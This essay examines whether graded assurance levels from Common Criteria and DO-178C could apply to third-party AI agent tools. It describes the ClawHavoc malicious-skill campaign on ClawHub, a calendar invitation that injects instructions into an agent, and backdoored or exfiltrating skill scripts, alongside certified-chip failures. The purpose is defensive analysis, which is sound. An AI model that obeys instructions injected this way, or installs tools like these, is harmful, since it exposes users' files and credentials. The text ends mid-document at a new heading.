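# Graded assurance levels for third-party AI agent tools: what Common Criteria and DO-178C can and cannot lend

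## Agent tools and the idea of an assurance level

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running commands, browsing the web or sending messages. This software, called the runtime, loads extra components, passes the model's calls to them and enforces any permissions that exist. Many of these components come from third parties the user doesn't know. An "agent tool" is any such third-party component, whether a skill, a plugin or an MCP server.

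Anyone who installs an agent tool has to decide whether to trust it, often knowing little more than its name, a short description and a download count. Other industries have faced the same problem and responded with graded levels of assurance. Two examples are Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, and DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Whether similar levels could work for agent tools depends on what these tools are and what people could learn from a tool's level.

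### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads and follows for a kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

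The only file a skill must contain is SKILL.md. Here is one for an imaginary skill that adds up invoices:

```
---
name: invoice-totals
description: Adds up PDF invoices. Use when someone asks what they owe.
---

# Adding up invoices

1. Ask which folder holds the invoices.
2. Run `python scripts/total.py <folder>`.
3. Report the total, and name any invoice the script could not read.
4. Never pay an invoice without asking first.
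```

The lines between the dashes are metadata. Everything below them is plain English addressed to the model, which reads it and usually complies. The code is in a separate file, `scripts/total.py`, an ordinary program that the computer executes without any interpretation by the model. Step 2 tells the model to run that program. Step 4 states a safety rule, but only as an instruction to the model, so nothing in the format blocks a payment if the model misreads the rule or obeys a contrary instruction planted in an invoice.

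Skills load in three stages, called discovery, activation and execution in the Agent Skills standard. At startup, the runtime puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's context, the text the model can read. Anthropic estimates in its *Agent Skills* documentation that this takes up about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a user asks "how much do I owe?", the model matches the question to the skill's description and reads all of SKILL.md. It then follows the steps in that file, opening other files or running scripts as directed.

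In this process, a script's output enters the context, but its source code never does. If `total.py` also copied every invoice to a stranger's server, the model would receive only the correct total. Li and colleagues make the general point that an agent acts on a script's result without having observed what the script did to produce it.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin is a directory that can hold skills, MCP servers and "hooks", which are commands that run at fixed moments, such as after every edit. The model decides whether to use a skill, but the runtime runs a hook every time its set moment occurs. An enabled plugin is part of every session, even when the user doesn't need it.

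(The word had a tamer meaning in 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT plugins ran on their providers' own servers, could perform only the operations in a declared list, and had to pass a review before publication. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024 after few developers or users took them up. Li and colleagues use them as the yardstick for what later formats gave up in exchange for flexibility.)

An MCP server is a program that provides tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. The server declares a set of functions, each with a description and typed inputs. The model picks a function, the runtime sends the call, and the server returns a result. A server can be a local process on the user's machine or a remote service. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the protocol's development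 kits above 400 million.

A typed interface is more reassuring than a page of English in one respect, because the model can only fill in defined parameters. But the types describe only what goes in and what comes out, not what the server does in between. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) observes that a server that offers to search files may also run arbitrary commands, and the Model Context Protocol has no means of detecting this. The protocol's specification classes tools as arbitrary code execution, instructs implementers to distrust a tool's description of its own behavior unless it comes from a trusted server, and requires the user's consent before any call, but it also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles.

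### Whose permissions the tool acts with

On an ordinary computer, an agent tool usually runs with the user's own access. Anthropic says of plugins, "what the plugin runs, it runs as you." Red Hat Developer (2026) concludes that installing a plugin means trusting its developer, and every step of that developer's release process, with the same access the user has.

The runtime can considerably limit what a tool can access. A skill run through Claude's API is confined to a sealed container with no network access. In Claude Code, the same skill has, by default, the same network access as any other program on the machine. We therefore can't judge whether a skill is dangerous without knowing where it will run. A remote MCP server can't read the user's disk directly, but it receives whatever the agent sends it and can use any account access the user has granted.

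Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what users approve, which is roughly the skill's description, and what they grant, which is anything the agent can do, in every later session. The approval remains in force even if the skill's contents change. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran live ransomware through a skill after a single approval. The skill format has an optional field where an author can list the tools a skill may use. Claude Code applies this field, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents does not.

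### The malicious skills on ClawHub

These risks materialized in early 2026 on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw runs on the user's machine and can execute shell commands, change files and make network requests. Unless the user confines it, it can damage "basically your entire system", according to VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service. Bhardwaj reports that developers could at the time publish a skill on ClawHub without a formal review, a signature or a declaration of what the skill would access.

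The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and found 341 malicious, or about 12%. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Many outlets, including The Hacker News (2026), reported the figures in February. In an update on February 16, Koi reported that the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills and the number of malicious ones to 824.

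The count had more than doubled while the share had fallen to under 8%. Neither share says how likely a given user was to install a bad skill, because listings are not installations and the attackers had mass-produced near-copies under slightly different names. Other counts differ because they count other things. The security firm Antiy found 1,184 malicious packages in the marketplace's historical repository, by Bhardwaj's account. Koi sells protection against this kind of attack, which is a reason to look at its numbers twice, but it published the names of all 341 skills, and one of its researchers, Oren Yomtov, checked each finding by hand. (The first pass was the work of an OpenClaw bot, in whose voice Koi wrote the report.)

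In the main campaign, each skill had professional-looking documentation whose prerequisites section told the reader to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The skill contained English instructions that led to the malware, but not the malware itself, so a check of the bundled scripts alone could have found nothing wrong.

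The six skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two of them appeared to offer working search for a prediction market, but a backdoor deep inside the search code opened during normal use.

ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill. Skills judged benign are approved automatically, suspicious ones get a warning, and malicious ones are blocked. OpenClaw told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe." Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills still available, some with the audit result "Pass". OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. OpenClaw's *Security* documentation now refers users to audit labels and risk levels, so agent tools already have labels of a sort, but it is much less clear what a user may conclude from one.

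### What assurance is

Assurance is justified confidence that a product does what its developer claims. It requires both a claim and grounds for believing it, and agent tools are weak on both.

The claim a skill makes is its description, which can run to 1,024 characters but is often a sentence or two. "Adds up PDF invoices" leaves open whether the skill may use the network, keep copies, or read other folders. Li and colleagues note that nobody can establish that a skill stays within its stated purpose when the statement is too vague to check against. Grounds for the claim are also hard to obtain. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary software interface can be verified against its schema before use, but a skill can be verified only in part. An examiner can read every line of SKILL.md and still not know everything a model will do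 with it across all the requests users might make.

Several other things are easy to mistake for assurance, as an imaginary case shows. Suppose a real, registered company publishes the invoice skill and signs it with its own key, and the signature verifies. The totals are always right, fifty thousand people have installed the skill, and most give it five stars. However, `total.py` also sends a copy of every invoice to a server that the company rents.

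The invoice skill has all its advertised functionality, that is, all the features it is supposed to have, but a list of features does not show what else a product does. Someone testing the search in the prediction-market skills on ClawHub could likewise have got sensible results just as the backdoor opened. Security features are also functionality. If the invoice skill offered to encrypt its reports, a user would still need some reason to believe that the encryption works and that no unencrypted copy goes elsewhere.

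The thieving skill also has a valid digital signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature establishes where the file came from but doesn't show what it does. A hijacked account is a closer real-world route to this case than the ClawHavoc malware. As Li and colleagues point out, an attacker who takes over a respected developer's distribution channel inherits everyone who already uses the skill. If the attacker also obtains the signing key, the next malicious version will verify. In ClawHavoc, Koi found only an "ad-hoc" signature on the Mac version, a kind that names no developer.

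Identity is still useful because it exposes tampering in transit and lets a marketplace ban a publisher or a victim sue one. Most current advice also relies on it. Anthropic tells users to take skills only from trusted sources, and the names of Claude Code's plugin marketplaces distinguish official, community and third-party ones. These labels identify who runs the catalog, but a plugin from any of them can run code with the user's privileges. Anthropic also advises reading every file in a skill before using it. That advice does concern assurance, but it leaves the examination to the user, who is the person least likely to have the time or training for it.

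Popularity is the weakest of the stand-ins. Attackers can inflate download counts and ratings, and even honest ratings come from people who can check whether the total is right but not where their invoices went. Li and colleagues cite a July 2026 campaign that collected cloud credentials and access keys from developers' machines and passed 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

### Four roles and two ways to grade

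If users can't examine tools themselves, someone else must, and formal schemes divide the work among four roles. The developer builds the tool and states what it does. The evaluator, normally a laboratory, examines the tool against that statement. The certifier reviews the evaluator's work and issues the certificate. The relying party is the person or organization that decides to use the tool because of the label. Keeping the evaluator and certifier separate means that a second party checks the evaluation, which matters most when the developer pays the laboratory.

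ClawHub fills some of these roles. The publisher is the developer, VirusTotal does an evaluator's job, and the marketplace displays the result. But a benign verdict leads straight to approval, so nobody reviews the evaluation before the label appears, as a certifier would. The relying party's position is also odd, because an agent may well choose the tool by matching a request to the developer's description, while the person whose files are at stake never sees the label. Koi's bot, for example, had been regularly fetching new skills from ClawHub before it raised the question of who was vetting them.

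A graded assurance scheme also needs a rule for distinguishing its levels, and Common Criteria and DO-178C use different rules. Common Criteria assigns Evaluation Assurance Levels from 1 to 7 according to how thoroughly an evaluator has examined the product. DO-178C assigns software levels from A to E according to how severely a fault would affect the aircraft, and it requires more rigorous work from the developer when the effect would be worse.

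## How Common Criteria grades an evaluation

Common Criteria lets a buyer, often a government agency, rely on someone else's examination of a firewall, a smart card or an operating system. A companion manual, the Common Evaluation Methodology, lists the checks an evaluator must make and record. The developer hires an accredited laboratory as the evaluator. The certifier usually belongs to a national program called a scheme.

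### From the boundary to the certificate

The developer first defines which part of the product the laboratory will examine. Everything else, such as the underlying operating system or a company's login server, counts as the environment. The developer then writes a Security Target, which describes the part being evaluated, the threats it must withstand, the developer's assumptions about the environment, and the security requirements it meets. The requirements may come from a Protection Profile, a shared set written for one category of product, such as network devices.

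The developer must also support these claims with evidence, including at least user manuals, a description of the product's interfaces, and a record tying the version number to the exact build in the laboratory. Higher levels require more evidence, up to source code and mathematical models.

Patel (2026) describes the laboratory's work in *SoK*, a study of how evaluations go wrong, drawing on experience evaluating network and server products at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Practice elsewhere may differ. Evaluators unpack the product and follow the developer's manual to put it in the "evaluated configuration", the exact settings to which the certificate will apply. In much of their testing, they try to make the product do something forbidden. For example, they might present a deliberately broken digital certificate and check that the product rejects it for the right reason.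 They also check the product's behavior against the claims in its Security Target. If the Security Target lists twelve encryption options and the evaluator finds nine, work on that requirement stops until the developer amends the document.

The evaluators then look for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them. They send their full report to the certifier, who checks it and issues the certificate. The public can read the Security Target and a certification report, but not the evaluators' report.

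A certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined this version of the product, in this configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, and that a certifier reviewed the work. Patel stresses that it doesn't mean the product is free of vulnerabilities, and that it doesn't extend to other settings, the next version or features outside the evaluation boundary. The laboratory may never have examined the features that customers use most.

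Different configurations of the same product version can receive separate certificates. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable database of nearly 7,000 certificates, lists two French ones from 2026 for the same version of a smart-card program because the developer offers it in two configurations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page advises buyers not to judge risk by an evaluation alone, and to consider other factors such as the vendor's reputation.

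### What each level adds

An Evaluation Assurance Level is a set of requirements for the developer and the evaluator. The current edition of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), defines seven levels. Each level above the first includes every requirement of the level below, or a stricter version of that requirement.

| Level | Official name | What it adds | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|---|
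| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests of the product as sold, against its interface description and manuals; a search for publicly known flaws | Basic, using known flaws |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A full Security Target, a basic design description, the developer's own test results, secure delivery | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | A fuller design description, wider test coverage, controls against tampering during development | Basic |
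| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A module-by-module design and the source code of the security functions, of which the evaluator studies a part | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a notation with fixed rules; well-structured code | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies; a simple, layered design mapped completely to the code | High |
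| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification and high-level design; the evaluator confirms all of the developer's tests | High |

The developer's burden grows unevenly across the levels. A laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. According to Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be affordable for a product already on the market, because a developer seeking EAL5 or higher has probably designed the product with that level in mind. EAL7 is practical only for products with a small, tightly focused set of security functions.

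An EAL indicates how thoroughly a product was evaluated, not how secure it is. Common Criteria India, the country's official scheme, says that higher levels "do not necessarily imply 'better security'" and mean only that the evaluator verified the developer's claims more extensively. A product with modest security claims can therefore receive a high EAL if those claims are checked thoroughly.

### Grading the attacker

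The last column of the table uses AVA_VAN, a separate Common Criteria scale from 1 to 5 that grades the search for vulnerabilities. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator looks up publicly known weaknesses and tests whether they work. From AVA_VAN.2 up, the evaluator also uses the developer's design documents to look for new weaknesses. At levels 3 to 5, the product must resist attackers with more skill and resources.

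A higher EAL doesn't always require a higher AVA_VAN level. EAL2 and EAL3 both use AVA_VAN.2, so the extra work at EAL3 doesn't prepare the product for a more capable attacker. A developer can also "augment" a level by adding a requirement from a higher one, which is what the plus sign in "EAL4+" means. The European Union's rules for digital identity wallets, as reproduced by Lexaris, combine an EAL4 evaluation with AVA_VAN.5 for the component that protects the wallet's keys. A developer can't omit any of EAL4's requirements and still claim that level.

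Evaluators work out how capable an attacker must be by giving points to each attack they find. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, summarizes the ranges in the common methodology:

- Time runs from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months.
- Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for several experts.
- Knowledge of the product runs from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets.
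- Opportunity runs from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access.

*Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also counts equipment. A higher total means that the attack requires a more capable attacker. A product passes if the evaluator finds no attack that the attacker specified for its level could carry out.

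Suppose someone sends a calendar invitation whose text contains instructions to the recipient's AI agent, and the agent obeys. The invitation took an afternoon to write and required no special skill, inside information or access. Before equipment is counted, the attack scores 1 point out of a possible 48. A product that is vulnerable to this attack should fail even AVA_VAN.2.

This scoring method suits smart cards better than agent tools. GlobalPlatform observes that remote attacks matter more than physical ones for connected devices, and calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic". Breaking one bank card may not be worth six months of expert work, but the same effort spent on a popular skill could compromise every machine that has it installed. The points for time and expertise are also based on human effort. If an AI system does the attacker's work, the same attack scores lower even though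 the product has not changed.

### A Security Target for a calendar skill

Real Security Targets are long and technical, but an imaginary one for a small skill can show how they work:

```
SECURITY TARGET: Calendar Helper 1.4.2 (simplified)

Purpose        Finds free times in the user's calendar and sends
               invitations.

Boundary       SKILL.md, find_times.py, send_invite.py, and the
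               library calsync 2.0, which connects to the calendar
               service.

Outside        The language model, the runtime, the calendar service.

Configuration  Runtime version 3.1, with no other tools installed.

There are three threats: the skill could copy appointments to a stranger (T1), an outsider could hide instructions to the agent in the text of an invitation (T2), and the skill could send an invitation the user didn't want (T3).

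Assumptions    A1  The runtime runs the skill's files unaltered.
               A2  The user reads a message before confirming it.

Requirements   R1  The files inside the boundary contact only the
                   calendar service.
               R2  find_times.py outputs start and end times, never
                   the titles or text of events.
               R3  send_invite.py shows the recipients and the text,
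                   and sends nothing until the user confirms.
```

A laboratory could test all of this. For R1, the evaluator would run the skill and record every network connection. For R2, they would fill a calendar with events containing planted instructions and check that none of the text reaches the output. For R3, they would refuse the confirmation and check that nothing leaves the machine.

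Now the developer moves calsync from "Boundary" to "Outside" and changes nothing else. R1 is unchanged and still true, because the two scripts hand everything to calsync and never contact anyone themselves. If calsync sends a copy of each appointment to an advertising company, that is now a fact about the environment, and the certificate does not address T1. A careful evaluator may object, but the developer has a respectable excuse, since another company wrote the library and won't provide design documents for it. Patel advises developers who can't find anyone to produce evidence for a component to get a commitment in writing or leave the component out.

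An added assumption can do as much damage. Suppose the developer restores the boundary but writes, "A3: Everyone who can put text into the user's calendar is trustworthy." Under that assumption T2 cannot arise, so the developer deletes T2 and R2, and the evaluator has no reason to test what find_times.py outputs. But anyone who knows the user's email address can often put text into the calendar by sending an invitation. The certificate would be correct but would provide no assurance against the 1-point attack described above. Patel's more ordinary example is a product whose Security Target leaves password checking to a company's directory server. Each such delegation may be reasonable, but enough of them "hollow the evaluation out."

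The emptied versions also cost less to examine in depth because they contain less. A developer with a fixed budget might get EAL4 for the skill without calsync but only EAL2 for the whole skill. A buyer comparing the levels would wrongly choose the EAL4 evaluation, which leaves out calsync.

Even the honest version has two large gaps. Its configuration allows no other tools, so the certificate stops applying as soon as the user installs a second skill. The language model is also outside the boundary, so the laboratory never tests whether an agent that has read SKILL.md follows it. Bringing the model inside wouldn't obviously help, because evaluators test a requirement by going through a list, such as the permitted encryption options, and no one can list a model's learned behavior. Patel considers it an open problem what a security requirement for such a component should contain.

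### Why the United States dropped the levels

From October 2007, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, accepted products evaluated at EAL4 or above, as well as products that conformed to a government Protection Profile. It stopped accepting EAL-based evaluations in 2013, according to *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing* by Black Box, a hardware vendor. Black Box says that NIAP wanted results that laboratories could repeat, and that buyers had found products hard to compare because their functional requirements differed.

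Other companies in the business describe similar problems. Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* describes an "arms race" toward higher levels, which made evaluations slower and more expensive because laboratories had more evidence to review. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* says that vendors typically drew a narrow boundary to get through evaluation quickly, then advertised the level without mentioning the boundary. These firms sell certified products or advice on certification, so they aren't neutral, but their complaints are what one would expect from the calendar example.

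NIAP's replacement is called exact conformance. Under the older rules, a developer who used a Protection Profile could still add requirements to it. *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), from the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), defines exact conformance to mean that a Security Target takes all its requirements from the profile. The profile can include options, some left to the developer and others compulsory if the product has the relevant feature. It also comes with prescribed tests, so two laboratories examining two firewalls should do much the same work.

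The United States gave up depth of evaluation. Patel reports that these evaluations require a search of public sources and some penetration testing against a basic attacker, someone with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Buyers can now compare firewalls, but the certificate can't show that one firewall withstood a much more capable attacker than another.

Exact conformance did not entirely solve the problem of shrunken boundaries, because a developer could satisfy every requirement in a profile that did not cover the product's main purpose. In February 2025 NIAP revised its rules to require that an evaluation cover a product's "core functionality", defined as the main purpose for which the vendor markets it. In *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, the testing laboratory atsec expects NIAP to ask a vendor whose product has wireless networking why its evaluation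 leaves out the requirements for wireless clients.

### International recognition and Europe's two levels

A certificate is worth more to a developer if other countries accept it. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that 36 countries had joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement by August 2025. Members accept certificates based on a jointly developed Protection Profile but, for other products, recognize assurance only up to EAL2 plus procedures for fixing flaws, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from the German cybersecurity agency BSI. Other members therefore don't have to recognize most of the extra assurance in an EAL5 certificate.

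Some members accept certificates but don't issue them. The United Kingdom joined this group in 2019, when it closed its own scheme. It gave a different reason from the American one. Its National Cyber Security Centre thought that evaluating individual products had become less relevant to security as a whole, and few British buyers or developers wanted certificates.

Europe kept the grades under an older agreement among European countries, which recognized certificates up to EAL4 for most products and higher ones for smart cards and certain secure hardware (Viou, 2026). The EU has replaced its members' separate schemes with a common one, the EUCC, which ENISA's *EUCC in Application!* (2025) announced as open on February 27, 2025. National schemes in the EU could no longer issue new certificates from the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*.

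The EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high". Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), AVA_VAN.1 and 2 on the attacker scale count as substantial, and AVA_VAN.3 to 5 count as high. Certificates still carry an EAL, but the label buyers see shows "substantial" or "high" and the AVA_VAN number.

A "substantial" label can mean little more than a search for known flaws. "High" begins at AVA_VAN.3, which assumes an attacker with only Enhanced-Basic potential, two steps below what Common Criteria calls high. The AVA_VAN number on the label is therefore more informative than the word. AVA_VAN.4 and 5 are generally available only for smart cards, secure hardware and a few other products for which evaluators have agreed on specific methods. An agent tool would need a national authority's special approval to go beyond AVA_VAN.3, unless Europe first developed such a method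 for agent tools.

Several of the EUCC's other rules address the weaknesses of a grade on its own. Developers can't assess themselves. The certifier must check that the level suits the risk of the product's intended use. The certificate or its accompanying report must specify whether it covers the whole product or only parts, and the developer may advertise the certification only within that scope. A December 2025 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), also requires ENISA to publish the Security Target for every certificate. A buyer who reads it can find out that calsync was left outside the evaluation.

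### What the American retreat implies for a new ladder

Assurance tiers for agent tools would repeat the old American problem if developers wrote their own claims and the tiers graded only the depth of the check. The emptied calendar skill could then receive a higher tier than the complete one. Each category of tool would first need its own Protection Profile, with a boundary that includes every file in the package and every function the developer advertises. The profile would also have to limit assumptions to conditions that the runtime enforces or a user can verify, which would exclude A3.

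Writing these profiles would take a lot of work. The nearest existing one is probably the profile for application software, AppSW-iTC's *cPP APP SW* (2022), which predates the skill format by three years. A skill's scripts might fit that profile, but its English instructions fit it poorly.

There is still a good argument for keeping some gradation. The two ClawHub skills with a backdoor in their search code were new, so checking public vulnerability records would have found nothing. A scheme that stopped at the depth of current American evaluations could easily have passed them. Europe's experience with smart cards suggests that deeper grades are workable where evaluators share a catalog of attacks and agree on how to rate them. Agent tools would need such a catalog before a tier could be credible evidence of resistance to a skilled attacker.

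A scale for agent tools would also have to introduce requirements in a different order. Common Criteria doesn't require source code until EAL4, because commercial developers guard it and reading it is expensive. A skill usually consists of instructions and scripts, which an evaluator can read at the lowest level. The operator of a remote MCP server, however, can keep its code private and change it at any time.

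The most serious mismatch between Common Criteria and agent tools is in who the attacker is. The AVA_VAN levels measure how well a product resists attack, and the evaluator relies heavily on documents from a developer who wants the product to pass. On ClawHub, the attackers were the publishers. A malicious publisher would write a plausible Security Target, supply clean test results and define the boundary of the evaluation to exclude the backdoor. Graded levels for agent tools would therefore have to treat the developer's evidence as possibly deceptive, starting at the lowest level.

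## Failures of products certified under Common Criteria

The best-known failures of certified products show what an evaluation can miss even when the developer, as far as anyone knows, wants the product to be secure and isn't trying to mislead the evaluator. In some cases, the flaw was in a function that the laboratory had examined. In one, it was in a function that the certificate excluded. In others, the Security Target assumed conditions that ordinary users don't have.

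### Flaws in what the laboratory examined

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can calculate the private key. Finding primes is slow on a small chip, so the German chipmaker Infineon used a shortcut in the software library on its smart cards and security chips that gave the primes a recognizable structure. In January 2017, researchers at Masaryk University's security research center, CRoCS, and two partner institutions discovered how to use this structure to calculate the private key from the public one without physical access to the device. CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), named after the attack, estimates that renting enough computing time to break a key costs no more than $76 for a 1024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2048-bit key.

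Chips with the flawed library had held certificates at EAL5+ since at least 2012, so the flaw went undetected for about five years. Infineon's TPM, a chip that guards a computer's keys, was certified at EAL4+, according to the security company RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017). CRoCS confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or even a thousand times higher. In *sec-certs* (2023), the study behind the certificate database of that name, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues tied 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that refer to those 16.

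Estonia's national identity cards were among the vulnerable products. In June 2017 every EU member state received a warning, but it named two other card products and the company that assembled them, not Infineon. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online.

The evaluators probably missed the flaw because they had no such attack to look for. Infineon's *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* attributes the discovery to "advanced mathematical methods", and Patel treats ROCA as a new discovery that no limited analysis could have ruled out. This explanation is only partly convincing, because evaluators at EAL5 have access to source code, while the researchers who found the flaw had none and did no reverse engineering. They exported many keys from smart cards and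 studied their statistics. A related mathematical method had also broken some Taiwanese citizen cards in 2013.

Three later cases concern ECDSA, a common method for producing digital signatures. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number *k*, derives a number *r* from it, and computes:

*s* = *k*⁻¹ (*h* + *d* · *r*) mod *n*

Here *h* is a digest of the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, which anyone can read. Someone who learns *k* for a single signature can therefore solve the equation for *d*. Partial information about *k* from many signatures is also enough.

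Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, in *TPM-FAIL*, timed a TPM made by STMicroelectronics and found that it signed faster when *k* was short. From about 40,000 signatures, they recovered the private key in 80 minutes. They did this with full control of the computer's operating system, but a TPM is supposed to protect its keys even then. (Their more alarming demonstration, in which a remote client stole a server's key over a network in about five hours, was on Intel's firmware-based TPM.)

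The STMicroelectronics chip was certified in 2018 at EAL4+ under a Protection Profile that required resistance to timing attacks. Moghimi and colleagues reported the flaw in May 2019, and Janovsky and colleagues later identified six certificates with vulnerable firmware. This failure is the hardest to excuse, because other researchers had used much the same method against the OpenSSL library in 2011. Since evaluators' reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the laboratory skipped the measurement, made it too coarsely or misread the result.

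*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a flaw that was much harder to spot. To compute *k*⁻¹, Infineon's library used Euclid's algorithm, a chain of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. Infineon had anticipated this and disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too small. Roche opened a YubiKey, a small device for signing in to websites, and held a probe above its chip to record electromagnetic signals. An attacker would need the device for only a few minutes. Calculating the private key afterwards took about a day.

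By then the flaw was 14 years old, and the chips and library had been through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or 5. Every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than 5.7 is vulnerable, and owners can't update the firmware. Roche suspects that all Infineon security chips that use the company's own library are also vulnerable, possibly including those in some passports. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. Germany's BSI found that the country's identity card was not vulnerable, and it recertified three Infineon TPMs with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

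The eighty evaluations were not fully independent chances to find the flaw, because they covered only four families of chip and, as Janovsky and colleagues note, the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations. Outside experts had missed the flaw too. Nobody had published a side-channel attack (one that exploits timing or other physical signals) on this form of Euclid's algorithm, which a 2020 paper had described as safe. Moghimi and colleagues had noticed that signing times on an Infineon TPM varied, but found no way to exploit this. CRoCS's *Minerva*, an account of a related flaw, lists a card from the same chip family among those that showed no leak. In 2017 CRoCS had even suggested that owners of chips vulnerable to ROCA switch to elliptic-curve cryptography, which includes ECDSA.

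Payment terminals were far cheaper to break. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examines two models of PIN entry device, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. The University of Cambridge, where the three researchers worked, explains that card details and the customer's PIN passed between card and terminal unencrypted. Security therefore depended on keeping attackers away from the wire. On the Ingenico, the researchers reached the wire through a compartment for changing SIM cards, using a bent paperclip, a needle and a short length of wire. They estimated that the attack should have cost $25,000, according to ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*.

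Patel counts this as a failure of certification, although it isn't clear that either terminal held a standard Common Criteria certificate rather than an approval from the payment industry. Patel says the failure happened because nobody had thought of such a cheap attack. The points system for rating attackers can't help here, because evaluators can only score the attacks they think of.

Secure chips are close to the best case for evaluation because, as Roche observes, manufacturers keep their hardware, software and protocols simple so that there is less to audit. A skill whose instructions a language model interprets is much harder to examine. Even top-tier certification of an agent tool could mean only that competent evaluators had tried the attacks known at the time, and the TPM-Fail case suggests that someone should also check whether they did.

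### A flaw that the certificate excluded

The Athena IDProtect smart card leaked the length of *k* in much the same way as the STMicroelectronics chip. CRoCS used an ordinary laptop and card reader to recover the card's private key from 2,100 signatures in about 30 minutes. The card had been certified at EAL4+, according to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2021), but its 2012 certificate explicitly excluded ECDSA from the security requirements.

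The flaw came from a cryptographic toolbox made by Atmel and certified in 2009, which offered "secure" and "fast" versions of its signing functions. According to its Security Target, the fast ones had no protection against side-channel attacks and "must not be used for secure data". The card used the fast versions anyway, which CRoCS confirmed in discussions with the vendor. CRoCS has "no idea" why the toolbox included them.

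The problem became known in 2019, seven years after the card's certificate and ten years after the toolbox's. CRoCS believes three other product lines are probably vulnerable. Janovsky and colleagues found 32 certificates that refer to vulnerable versions of the toolbox, but a reference doesn't prove that a product uses the fast functions.

Both certificates were accurate, as was the calendar skill's after its developer moved calsync outside the boundary. A customer could still buy an EAL4+ card for signing documents even though no laboratory had been required to test how it signed. Requiring the evaluation to cover every advertised function would have brought in the card's ECDSA signing, but it would have left the unprotected functions in the toolbox. Similarly, a skill could call an unprotected function in a highly rated library, and the user couldn't tell this from the library's tier.

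Some developers also rely on the evaluation boundary after a flaw has become public. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to certified products with known vulnerabilities. In several, the developers argued that the vulnerability was outside the evaluated part of the product, but their reasoning was in a report that isn't public.

### Assumptions that don't hold in use

Computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro made a well-known criticism of the EAL4 evaluation of Windows in the early 2000s. As Janovsky and colleagues summarize it, the evaluation assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", so the level meant little in practice for anyone in a different situation. His argument doesn't depend on any particular flaw, because an office computer used to open attachments from strangers didn't meet the assumption even on the day of the certificate, however carefully the laboratory had worked.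 The problem could therefore affect every copy of that version in ordinary use.

Janovsky and colleagues give the starker example of a certified network camera. Its certification report states that attackers have "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the camera's local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the network interface, which is the obvious place to attack a network camera. An evaluation of an AI agent tool would make the same kind of assumption if it treated everyone who can put text into a user's calendar as trustworthy.

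Evaluators examine a product under the conditions in its Security Target, so it would be unfair to call either case an oversight by the laboratory. Buyers have to work out whether those conditions match their own, and few users of a free skill would do that.

### Whether higher levels go with fewer flaws

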